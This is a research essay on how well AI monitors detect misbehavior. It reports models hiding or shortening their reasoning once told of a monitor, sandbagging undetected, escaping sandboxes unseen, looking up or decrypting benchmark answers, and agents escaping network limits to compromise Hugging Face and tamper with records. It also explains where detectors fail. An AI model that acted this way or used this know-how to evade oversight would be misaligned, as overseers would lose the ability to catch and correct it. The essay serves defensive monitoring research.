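Researchers publish many of their tests online so that others can repeat them, and later models then train on those tests, a problem called contamination. Contamination inflates a model's scores on tests of skill. It can also make a model look better behaved than it is on tests for misbehavior, because a model that has read a description of the test knows both that it is being tested and what the test is for. The results above suggest that knowing the test's purpose does more to undermine the test than knowing that it is one.

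A model with internet access can find a test's answers even if it didn't learn the test in training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, had leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and pages on the software site GitHub, where a model could come across them in its search results. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 went further, recognizing which test it was taking and decrypting the answers.

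Other testers have found similar cases. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up the answers to benchmark questions. The research organization METR saw models obtain the reference answers used to check their work. The models could have done this without planning to deceive anyone, because looking up the answer is an efficient way to get a high score. A test that allows it does not measure the ability it was meant to measure.

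The effect of publication on misbehavior tests is hard to measure, because a newer model differs from an older one in much more than the text it was trained on. A counterpart to McLean and Pontiff's comparison would take pairs of similar tests, publish one of each pair and keep the other private. If later models improved more on the published tests than on the private ones, the difference would measure how much publication had weakened the tests. This design would also separate the effect of publication from that of general test awareness, since a model that recognizes tests by their style should do equally well on both.

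Developers can try to keep documents about monitors and tests out of the training data. Haskins and colleagues suggest this for documents about monitoring, and *Out of Context Obfuscation* supports it for descriptions of how probes fail. Anthropic's report on BrowseComp includes a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find a document and filter it out. The string works only if developers look for it and copies of the document keep it. News articles and forum discussions usually repeat the interesting part of a test without the string. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from finding the material through a web search while it works, or from recognizing an unpublished test by its details.

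## Measurements of released models

In the experiments with penalties and synthetic documents, researchers knew exactly what they had changed in each model. Tests of released models lack that advantage, but they measure the systems people use. Over the year to December 2026, the results of these tests went from mostly reassuring to worrying.

### Early results, December 2025 to April 2026

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning caused no material loss of monitorability in the runs they studied. Their tests were sensitive enough to detect such a loss, since they did so when the team deliberately put reward pressure on a model's chain of thought.

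In January, METR (2026) found that reading a model's reasoning helped monitors more with some models than with others. METR had agents carry out a hidden side task during other work. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, but the gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, which may have left out the evidence. Monitors also caught Sonnet very often without its reasoning, so they had less room to improve.

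When the monitors saw only actions, an agent's chance of success seemed to depend on its time horizon relative to the monitor's. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long people take to do them. An action monitor can therefore lose power just because newer agents have longer time horizons.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure CoT controllability. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but continued to break it.

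Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, and all models scored lower the longer they reasoned. Reinforcement learning seemed to help keep controllability low, since one small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training on math problems. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. It added that nobody knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and it began publishing them for each new leading model.

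In April, METR (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on only 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. The models' average controllability on tasks unlike the training examples rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. METR thinks developers are unlikely to train for controllability directly, but the result suggests a little accidental training pressure could raise it.

### Controllability in GPT-6 Astra

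The low scores soon rose. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases when its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones.

Compliance rose by 14 percentage points from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and by 45 points from Sol to Astra. The two increases are similar when measured in odds (successes divided by failures). Sol's odds of complying were about 11 times those of GPT-5.5 Thinking, and Astra's were about 8 times Sol's. On this scale, the rise began with Sol, a generation before Astra.

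The measured level of control over reasoning depends heavily on the test. AISI examined Astra before its release and found that the model followed an instruction about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. In both tests, Astra scored far higher and control weakened as the reasoning got longer.

In one example, OpenAI told models to think about anything except the trivia question they were answering. In their visible reasoning, GPT-5.5 and Sol discussed the odd instruction and then the question. Astra described a quiet, sunlit room instead, then answered correctly. This shows that a model's visible reasoning can have nothing to do with its answer. But recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra could plan something complicated while writing about an unrelated subject.

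### Astra with no instruction to hide

Controllability measures what a model can do with its reasoning when asked. To measure how much the reasoning normally reveals, OpenAI ran the tests by Guan and colleagues on Astra and Sol, with Sol as the monitor. The scores can't be compared directly with those from December 2025, because Guan and colleagues had since changed how they select test problems. Comparing the two models with each other is fairer, since both had the same monitor.

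Whether g-mean² rose or fell from Sol to Astra depended on what the monitor could read. Astra's was lower at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read the chain of thought alone or the full context (reasoning and actions), and higher when the monitor read actions alone. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions.

Only part of the gain for action monitors is encouraging. On two sets of questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged more often than Sol's that a planted cue had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a real improvement. On another test, both models secretly passed on the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them more clumsily. Two further gains came from the monitor's errors about Sol.

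Most of the loss for CoT monitors came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that affects how long a model thinks, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. When both models wrote longer chains of thought, the gap closed on a sabotage test, a set of impossible coding tasks, and a set of health questions with missing evidence.

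The whole loss matters to a developer who runs both models at the same setting, but the comparison at equal length is more useful for finding the cause, because it separates the effect of writing less from the effect of writing something less revealing. On tests of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra was still harder to monitor than Sol at equal length. The planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Astra also described its workarounds on the impossible coding tasks in milder terms than Sol did. OpenAI does not regard this as a clear sign of deliberate obfuscation, but the monitor misses the evidence whether or not the obfuscation is deliberate.

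The evidence so far does not show that any of these losses is adaptation. In these tests, OpenAI had not told Astra about a monitor or given it a reason to hide anything, although the model may have assumed that someone was reading.

### Astra when it knows about the monitor or tries to evade it

OpenAI then told Astra to misbehave and varied what Astra knew about the monitor. OpenAI removed the instruction to misbehave from each transcript before the monitor read it. Astra rarely attacked the honeypot on its own, so the tests measure how visible its misbehavior would be, not how often it would occur.

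| Task | What Astra was told | CoT-only monitor | Monitor with full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a honeypot | nothing about monitoring | caught 100% | caught 100% |
| Attack a honeypot | that a CoT-only monitor was present | caught substantially fewer | caught 100% |
| Attack a honeypot | to evade the monitor | caught fewer still | caught 100% |
| Sabotage simulated company services | to hide the sabotage | missed many more than for Sol | missed almost none |
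| Escape a sandbox | to do so as a private side task | missed some, mainly at low effort | missed none |
| Underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge | to evade detection | caught under 11% | caught almost none |
| Underperform on software tasks | to evade detection | caught none | caught 2.1% |

The honeypot results isolate the effect of knowing about a monitor, because the model and the task stayed the same. Adding one sentence about the CoT monitor lowered its detection rate, even though the sentence didn't ask Astra to evade it. Astra wrote far less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. This is adaptation in the strict sense, and it agrees with the study by Haskins and colleagues, who taught models about monitors through documents. Sol had not responded to a monitor in this way.

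The added sentence also told Astra that the monitor could see only its reasoning, not its actions, which is a more useful hint than a general mention of monitoring. On the questions about dangerous knowledge, telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored made no difference until OpenAI also asked it to evade detection. The monitor then caught Astra in fewer than 11% of the cases where it had underperformed, but still caught Sol nearly every time.

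The monitor with full context almost never caught underperformance on those questions, for either Astra or Sol and regardless of what OpenAI had told the model, so it had almost no power to lose there. It was the first layer of OpenAI's production system and was not designed specifically to detect sandbagging, and a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. On the software tasks, it caught less than half of the underperformance before Astra tried to hide it, and almost none afterwards. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model sandbagged covertly.

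An attack on a server, by contrast, leaves evidence that Astra can't remove without giving up the attack. As the strategic classification model predicts, monitors with full context did well when the harmful act was conspicuous and badly when the only strong evidence was a remark in the reasoning.

Reasoning that a task requires also remained visible. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard math problems while it worked on software. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it couldn't solve them without written reasoning. Astra solved them, but a monitor with full context noticed the math every time. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the danger may be largely limited to misbehavior that needs little written reasoning. However, the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant math, which is easier than looking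 for unknown kinds of misbehavior. A model could also write down the harmless parts of a harmful plan and leave out the part that reveals the plan's purpose.

A flag doesn't guarantee a quick response. OpenAI's production system assigns each problem a priority and immediately alerts the security team only to those with the highest priority. In the sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided the highest priority, even though a monitor designed for the test missed almost nothing. The response to a lower-priority flag may come too late to prevent harm that happens within minutes.

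Astra could also influence the measurement. Its cheating on the impossible coding tasks became harder to detect when OpenAI asked it to be less monitorable, but no easier to detect when OpenAI asked it to be more monitorable. Sol's results hardly changed with either request. A model that can lower its monitorability at will might be easier to monitor in tests than in use, so a good score on a test it recognizes is weaker evidence than it used to be.

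### Fewer flags from a weaker monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) weighs the loss of monitorability against evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Part of that evidence comes from a simulation in which both models continued 54,218 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

The drop in monitorability makes it harder to tell whether Astra misbehaved less or the monitor missed more. Equal misbehavior by the two models would produce these counts if the monitor caught Astra's only 47% as often as Sol's (34/73). Such a large loss of detection is unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, since monitors with full context caught nearly all the sabotage even when Astra tried to hide it. Most of the drop in serious flags probably reflects less misbehavior.

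The case that Astra really improved is weaker for mild misbehavior, such as overstating confidence. Mild flags appeared in 19.5% of Sol's tasks and 13.6% of Astra's, and a detection rate 30% lower for Astra than for Sol would explain the entire difference. Evidence of mild deception is also more likely to be in the reasoning, where Astra reveals less. OpenAI could find out how much of the improvement is real by having people check a random sample of unflagged transcripts from both models.

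### AISI's measurements

A CoT monitor has nothing to read when a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning. AISI therefore measures how difficult a math problem a model can solve when it must answer immediately. It rates difficulty by the time a strong student would need, and reports the level at which the model solves half of the problems, called the no-CoT time horizon. In September, this was 30.9 minutes for Astra, nearly nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes.

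AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model evades monitors in practice. It also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Outside users receive summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and these summaries were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside monitor that relies on them would then lose most of its evidence even if the model had not changed.

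*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2, 2026) compiles AISI's pre-release tests of models and reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, without written reasoning Astra solved problems that would take a good student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being asked.

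The December report also covers monitors that read only actions. In the most weakly protected of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for another new model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

The 45% covers only runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried to escape. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the released model may refuse more often. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

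These figures count only escapes that the monitor misses, so they depend on both how often the model escapes and how often the monitor detects it. Suppose an older model escapes in 30% of attempts and the monitor misses half of those escapes, for a score of 15%. If a newer model escapes in 90% of attempts and the monitor still misses half, the score rises to 45%, although the monitor has lost no power. The increase shows that the danger has grown. To show that the monitor became weaker, AISI would have to report what share of the successful escapes the monitor caught.

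Other developers have seen similar changes. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and in one of AISI's tests the model wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The reasoning of some OpenAI agents, however, stayed transparent in actual incidents even as they tried to tamper with their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR found no evidence that any of them had successfully falsified their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

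### What in training changes monitorability

Between those two AISI assessments, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The paper measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the one it writes. Different parts of a model's development affected each measure.

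Pretraining and architecture affected what models could do without writing. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a vast amount of text, and perplexity measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better one might reach 8. Lower perplexity went with better reasoning in the absence of a chain of thought. Some changes to the architecture helped as well.

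Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The finding on reinforcement learning appears to contradict the one from March, which came from a single small model that practiced only math. The effect of reinforcement learning may depend on the training tasks. A model that practices following complicated instructions might learn to apply them to its reasoning too, but practicing only math gives a model no reason to learn this.

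Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect CoT monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Developers lower perplexity because doing so improves nearly everything a model does. If lower perplexity also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, ordinary progress will reduce CoT monitorability as a side effect.

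*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) presents evidence that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. This correlation alone is limited evidence of causation. Perplexity, data, architecture and training methods have all improved over the same few years, so each would correlate with that ability even if only one of them affected it. Economists had the same difficulty separating the effects of publication from those of cheaper trading, because the two coincided.

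### Reasoning accidentally exposed to the reward

In about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the process that set the reward, which created something close to a natural experiment. Anthropic had made the same mistake with some earlier models.

Letting a grader see the model's reasoning made no difference to the reward if the grader checked only whether the code ran or the answer was right. But a language model grading the quality of the work could have given less reward when the reasoning showed that the model had taken a shortcut. That would be a weaker and less consistent form of the pressure that OpenAI applied on purpose in its experiments that included a monitor in the reward.

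The 8% figure is also a poor guide to the size of any effect. METR needed only 240 examples to triple controllability, and 8% of a large training run is far more than that. But METR's examples demonstrated exactly the ability it was measuring, whereas an exposed episode affects the reasoning only if the grade depended on that reasoning. Mitrani and colleagues also found that obfuscation can spread to tasks outside the training set, so it could also occur on tasks in the 92% of episodes that were not exposed.

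To isolate the effect of the exposure, Anthropic would need a second Mythos Preview trained the same way without it, and no such model is known to exist. Earlier Claude models are a poor substitute because they differ from Mythos Preview in size and training, and Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of some of them too. Even the unexposed episodes could have changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, since penalties on a model's output can also affect its chain of thought.

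Critics think the exposure may be one reason Claude models long had much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did. Claude models may also not distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, which would make spillover more likely.

The history of the scores is ambiguous, however. At the time of the March study, newer Claude models had less control than some older ones. Less pressure from Anthropic on their reasoning could explain this, but so could longer reinforcement learning. Astra has since caught up with Claude, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's chain of thought directly. A model can therefore apparently gain this much control without such an accident, which weakens the case that the exposure explains Claude's scores but doesn't show that the exposure was harmless.

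### Is greater capability enough to explain the drop?

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the company is less and less able to rely on CoT monitoring. OpenAI attributes the rise in controllability mainly to Astra's greater general capability. It rules out significant direct grading of the reasoning and is quite confident that changes in architecture are not the cause. It also found that controllability rose together with the ability to work without a chain of thought. Google's similar experience supports a general cause over a mistake specific to OpenAI.

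Critics accept that capability explains part of the increase in no-CoT time horizon but doubt that it explains all of it. Based on earlier models and Astra's overall ability, one critic would have expected a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 31. On a logarithmic scale, capability would then account for 15% to 43% of the increase from Sol's 3.6 minutes. The expected range is a rough guess, and part of the excess could come from Astra having seen some of the test problems.

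The critics' argument about architecture is stronger. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers more than once. A loop lets a result from a late layer return to an early one without being written as text, which weakens the main reason to expect that reasoning the model needs will stay visible. OpenAI's denial concerns controllability, but a loop would mainly affect what the model can do without writing. The architecture could therefore have contributed to the loss of monitorability without affecting controllability. People familiar with OpenAI's position say that Astra uses the technique only a little and that the company considers the damage minimal so far.

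Critics also point to reinforcement learning, which had reduced controllability in March. But OpenAI found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. Something in that training probably taught the model to control its reasoning. A penalty on the reasoning could have done this, but so could spillover from graded outputs or practice with complicated instructions. OpenAI's assurance about direct grading does not rule out spillover or practice, and the company says it is still investigating.

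Training data is another possible explanation, since Haskins and colleagues showed that training on documents about monitoring can make models less open. This would fit Astra's behavior on the honeypot, where a mention of the monitor was enough to reduce its reasoning. It would not explain why Astra can solve harder math problems without writing out its reasoning.

Finally, critics observe that monitorability fell most on tests where the model might have a reason to conceal something, such as those of destructive actions and sabotage. They would expect a more even loss if Astra simply needed to write less. But on the sabotage test the gap largely closed at equal length, which is consistent with Astra writing less. The gap remained on the tests of destructive actions, so those are better evidence for the critics.

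Capability alone probably doesn't explain everything, because controllability and the ability to work without writing are different skills, and Pachocki and colleagues trace them to different parts of development. The disagreement is also partly about words. A looped architecture makes a model more capable, so a loss it causes can be attributed to either capability or a design decision. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can give up a design more easily than it can give up better prediction of text.

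### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to a prediction that developers could test, mostly with small models or checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

| Explanation | What should follow | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction of text | No-CoT ability rises in step with falling perplexity | Models of one design in several sizes |
| Looped layers | Astra does more without writing than its perplexity predicts | The same training with and without loops |
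| Tasks used in reinforcement learning | Controllability rises during training on some tasks but not others | Checkpoints from runs that leave out one group of tasks |
| Documents about monitoring | Evidence disappears mainly when the model expects a monitor | The same model with and without those documents |
| Feedback that reaches the reasoning | Incriminating remarks disappear faster than harmless ones | The same run with that feedback blocked |

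Only the last two explanations can involve adaptation, and only if the documents or feedback concern a detector. The first three would weaken a CoT monitor even if the model had never encountered one.

For the first comparison, draganover asks all leading developers to publish the relationship between their base models' perplexity and their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. If Astra lies on the same line as earlier models, perplexity is enough to explain its result. If it lies far above the line, the looped layers become the most likely explanation. The math problems would have to be new so that no model could have trained on them.

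Anthropic could use its accident in a similar way. If the exposed episodes came from particular kinds of task, it could check whether Mythos Preview's reasoning reveals less on those tasks than on comparable ones, and whether earlier models show the same difference in proportion to their exposure. A large difference would be hard to explain by capability. Finding only a small one would prove little, because generalization between tasks would shrink the difference.

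Outsiders can't yet do most of this work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how much monitoring detects, and how much reading the reasoning adds to detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of the three companies covers all four. Even all four indicators together would track only the size of a loss in detection. Explaining the loss would require the training comparisons in the table, which only the developers can run on their largest models.

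## Ways to keep detectors useful

A developer can protect its detectors before anyone establishes why Astra became harder to monitor. Each cause of lost detection power has at least a partial countermeasure, but every countermeasure has drawbacks, and some conflict with others.

### Keeping verdicts out of the reward

If a detector's verdict never affects the reward, training gives the model no direct incentive to evade it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with the design goal of not giving agents an incentive to obfuscate or evade. The system has four automated layers (activation probes, a model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation), followed by a human response.

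A monitoring system collects many examples of misbehavior, which would make convenient training data. Developers who leave these examples out of the reward give up some improvement in the model's behavior. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the penalized model cheated less than the unpenalized one, even though its monitor stopped working.

The verdicts can also influence training indirectly. Suppose a monitor flags a new model, and the developers change the training data and retrain until the flags stop. The verdicts then determine which model is kept, even though none was used as a reward. If the developers choose among four candidate fixes in each round, one round can make any outcome at most four times as likely as random choices would. These limits multiply because each round starts from the model that the last one produced. If random choices would lead to a model that hides its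 misbehavior 1 time in 10,000, six rounds can raise the chance to at most 41% (4⁶ = 4,096). After seven rounds the limit is above 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Real fixes probably stay far below these limits, but a long series of them is closer to training against the detector than to a single selection.

The harm from the leak depends on how developers respond to a flag. thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, argues that repeated testing can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that developers who keep patching the latest symptom are "sitting on a time bomb". Developers can limit the leak by writing down why each fix should remove the cause, counting the rounds of testing and fixing, and confirming the result with evidence that the original detector doesn't use.

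The economists Gans and Holden (2026) would deliberately include certain detector verdicts in the reward. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* models an agent that can break a rule and conceal the violation at some loss to itself. In an example with invented numbers, breaking the rule raises the agent's payoff by 1, concealment lowers it by 0.5, and detection lowers it by 50. An audit detects 90% of open violations and 10% of concealed ones.

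| Share of work audited | The agent's best choice | Chance that an audit catches a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | break the rule openly | 0.9% |
| 5% | break the rule and conceal it | 0.5% |
| more than 10% | obey | no violations |

Raising the audit rate from 1% to 5% makes the detector look worse because the agent starts to conceal its violations, but raising it above 10% stops the violations. If the penalty were 500 instead of 50, auditing slightly more than 1% of the work would be enough to stop them. However, if concealment erased the evidence completely, the agent would gain 0.5 from a concealed violation at any audit rate and under any penalty.

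This suggests a less absolute rule. A developer can reward or penalize an agent based on evidence that survives attempts to conceal it, such as a log the agent can't change, but shouldn't do so based on evidence that is easily removed, such as remarks in the chain of thought. The model also assumes that the agent weighs penalties rationally, and Gans and Holden caution that a nominal penalty may not change what a real agent prefers.

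Developers can also reduce what a model gains by cheating, which requires no detector. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Most of the tasks these agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the agents expected at worst to lose that credit, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than stopping. Gans and Holden propose giving some credit for stopping, though models would then probably give up on some tasks they could have finished.

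### Holding detectors back for final checks

In *Loss of Oversight* (AISI, May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training and reserve them for independent checks. They add that a held-out source should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources used in training.

A held-out test becomes less reliable if developers keep consulting it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test set gives an unbiased score only if whatever it measures is independent of the cases in it. Once one score influences what the developers try next, the next candidate depends partly on chance features of those cases. To show how misleading this can be, the statistician David Freedman simulated data in which no variable had any relation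 to the outcome. He kept the variables that looked significant, analyzed them again on the same data, and got what seemed to be real relationships.

If developers fix all their checks in advance, the damage is small. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard limit for *k* checks on *n* cases:

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*).

Since the exponential shrinks quickly with *n*, a modest test set supports a great many planned checks. The error can grow much faster with *k* when the checks are adaptive, meaning that each choice depends on earlier scores. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) puts it at about √(*k*/*n*), compared with √(log *k*/*n*) for checks fixed in advance.

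Blum and Hardt demonstrated the problem on a simulated competition with 12,000 yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. They submitted random guesses, kept those that scored above one half, and combined them by majority vote. The combined guess had a clearly inflated public score but did no better than a coin flip on the other 8,000 labels.

### How many checks a test set supports

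Suppose a developer has a held-out set of labeled transcripts, half of them bad, and scores each version of a monitor by the share of transcripts it judges correctly. The developer wants 95% confidence that every version's score is within 5 percentage points of its true accuracy. The formula above gives every column of the table except the last, which estimates how many random guesses Blum and Hardt's demonstration would need to create a false gain of 5 points.

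| Labeled transcripts | Checks fixed in advance | Adaptive checks, new transcripts for each | Adaptive checks, same transcripts, pass or fail only | Random guesses that create a false gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 | about 50 |
| 2,000 | 550 | 2 | 9 | about 100 |
| 4,000 | 12 million | 3 | 23 | about 200 |

The pass-or-fail column relies on an argument by Dwork and colleagues about how much information the answers reveal. Nine yes-or-no answers can produce only 2⁹ = 512 histories, so the developer can have arrived at only a few hundred different checks, and 2,000 transcripts are enough to evaluate them all. An exact score reveals much more than the one bit in a yes-or-no answer.

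A held-out set lasts even longer if the developer rarely fails the checks run on it, because an expected pass reveals almost nothing. The set of 4,000 transcripts supports about 130 adaptive checks instead of 23 if the developer retires it at the fourth failure. Dwork and colleagues built two methods on this principle. One, Thresholdout, compares the results of the same measurement on the training data and the held-out data. If the results agree, the analyst learns only that they agree, and if they don't, the analyst gets a score with random noise added. The number of checks Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

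Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder for competitions. It publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 2 points, the best score can improve at most about 50 times between 0 and 100, so competitors can learn little about individual labels from the scores. In Blum and Hardt's demonstration, the Ladder's score for the combined random guess stayed within the error that chance alone would produce.

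The Ladder's mathematical guarantee is weaker than its performance in practice. By my calculation from Blum and Hardt's theorem, guaranteeing that 100 adaptive checks are accurate to 5 points would require about 280,000 labeled transcripts with the Ladder, but 166,000 if each check used new transcripts. For 1,000 checks, the Ladder would require about 350,000, while using new transcripts each time would require about 2.1 million. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) found that a related method also beat the simple approach only with large datasets and many rounds. For a detector that a developer consults a few times a year, new transcripts are the better choice.

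A held-out test becomes unreliable sooner when teams share it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with the Ladder, the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. If ten teams at a company each received their own scores, the test would therefore need about ten times as many transcripts as it would for one team.

These limits describe the worst case, and ordinary use often does much less harm. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they re-analyzed a real competition in which 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, scored on 3,600 cases. The image benchmarks described earlier also remained useful after years of reuse.

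Testing a detector on more transcripts only guards against a model passing by chance. If the detector always misses one kind of cheating, a model that has shifted to that kind will pass however many new transcripts are checked. A developer who keeps changing a model until it passes a held-out detector may be selecting for that shift. Catching it requires a different detector, which is harder to obtain than more transcripts.

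### Combining detectors

Two detectors can cover for each other only if they miss different cases. Suppose each misses a share *m* of misbehavior, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ · *m*(1 − *m*).

For two detectors that each catch 80%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|
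| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

At a correlation of 1, the second detector catches nothing new, but it can still add false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, and they flag different ones, together they flag about 2%.

The correlation between two detectors' misses is hard to measure. If both detectors miss the same 4 of 100 bad transcripts, the true share that both miss could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, which is compatible with a correlation of 0 or of more than 0.3. Even if the misses were originally independent, the correlation can rise as the monitored system adapts, because a model can shift to the cases both detectors miss. Starting with independent misses makes such cases harder to find, because they initially make up 1 in 25 instances of misbehavior, instead of about 1 in 7 at a correlation of 0.6. In a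 LessWrong post introducing the AISI report, Taylor says that some of the work most worth doing is research into which monitors are likely to fail at the same time and for the same reasons.

Detectors that use different evidence are natural candidates to combine. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal in models' activations accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it while the model is working. A developer could pair such a probe with a chain-of-thought monitor.

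Combined detection methods can still miss a new kind of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on misbehavior unlike anything in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned models of six sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to judge transcripts, and combined them with two methods for flagging unusual cases. One measures how surprising the text is, and the other measures how far the monitor's activations are from those on its training examples. Measuring surprise helped more with detecting flattery of users, and measuring activation distance helped more with insecure code. But no method or combination caught even 20% of the insecure code or of the deception in an agent's tool calls. The researchers suggest that a monitor's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so a new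 failure looks like a familiar case.

How much two detectors catch together also depends on how they are arranged. The table assumes that both see every transcript and that either can raise a flag. In the two-stage designs described earlier, the second detector sees only what the first has flagged, so two independent detectors that each catch 90% of misbehavior catch 81% together. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, the two-stage designs that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built don't address models that learn to evade the probes during reinforcement learning.

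Layered monitoring also interrupts work. SecurityWeek describes a system in which probes inspect every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators. If the people on call can't show within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. The system also uses substantial computing power.

### Measuring again and replacing detectors

A detection rate applies only to the detector and monitored system it was measured on, so developers need to measure it again whenever either changes. They should also measure it on a fixed schedule, because checking only after something has gone wrong produces an unrepresentative record, and they will miss a gradual decline if they stop once the results look good. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the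 properties that oversight depends on.

A developer can notice a large drop in a detection rate with a manageable number of new bad transcripts. About 70 give an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Noticing a fall to 85% takes about 250. Finding them is harder, because if 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, a random sample would have to contain about 700,000 transcripts to include 70 bad ones.

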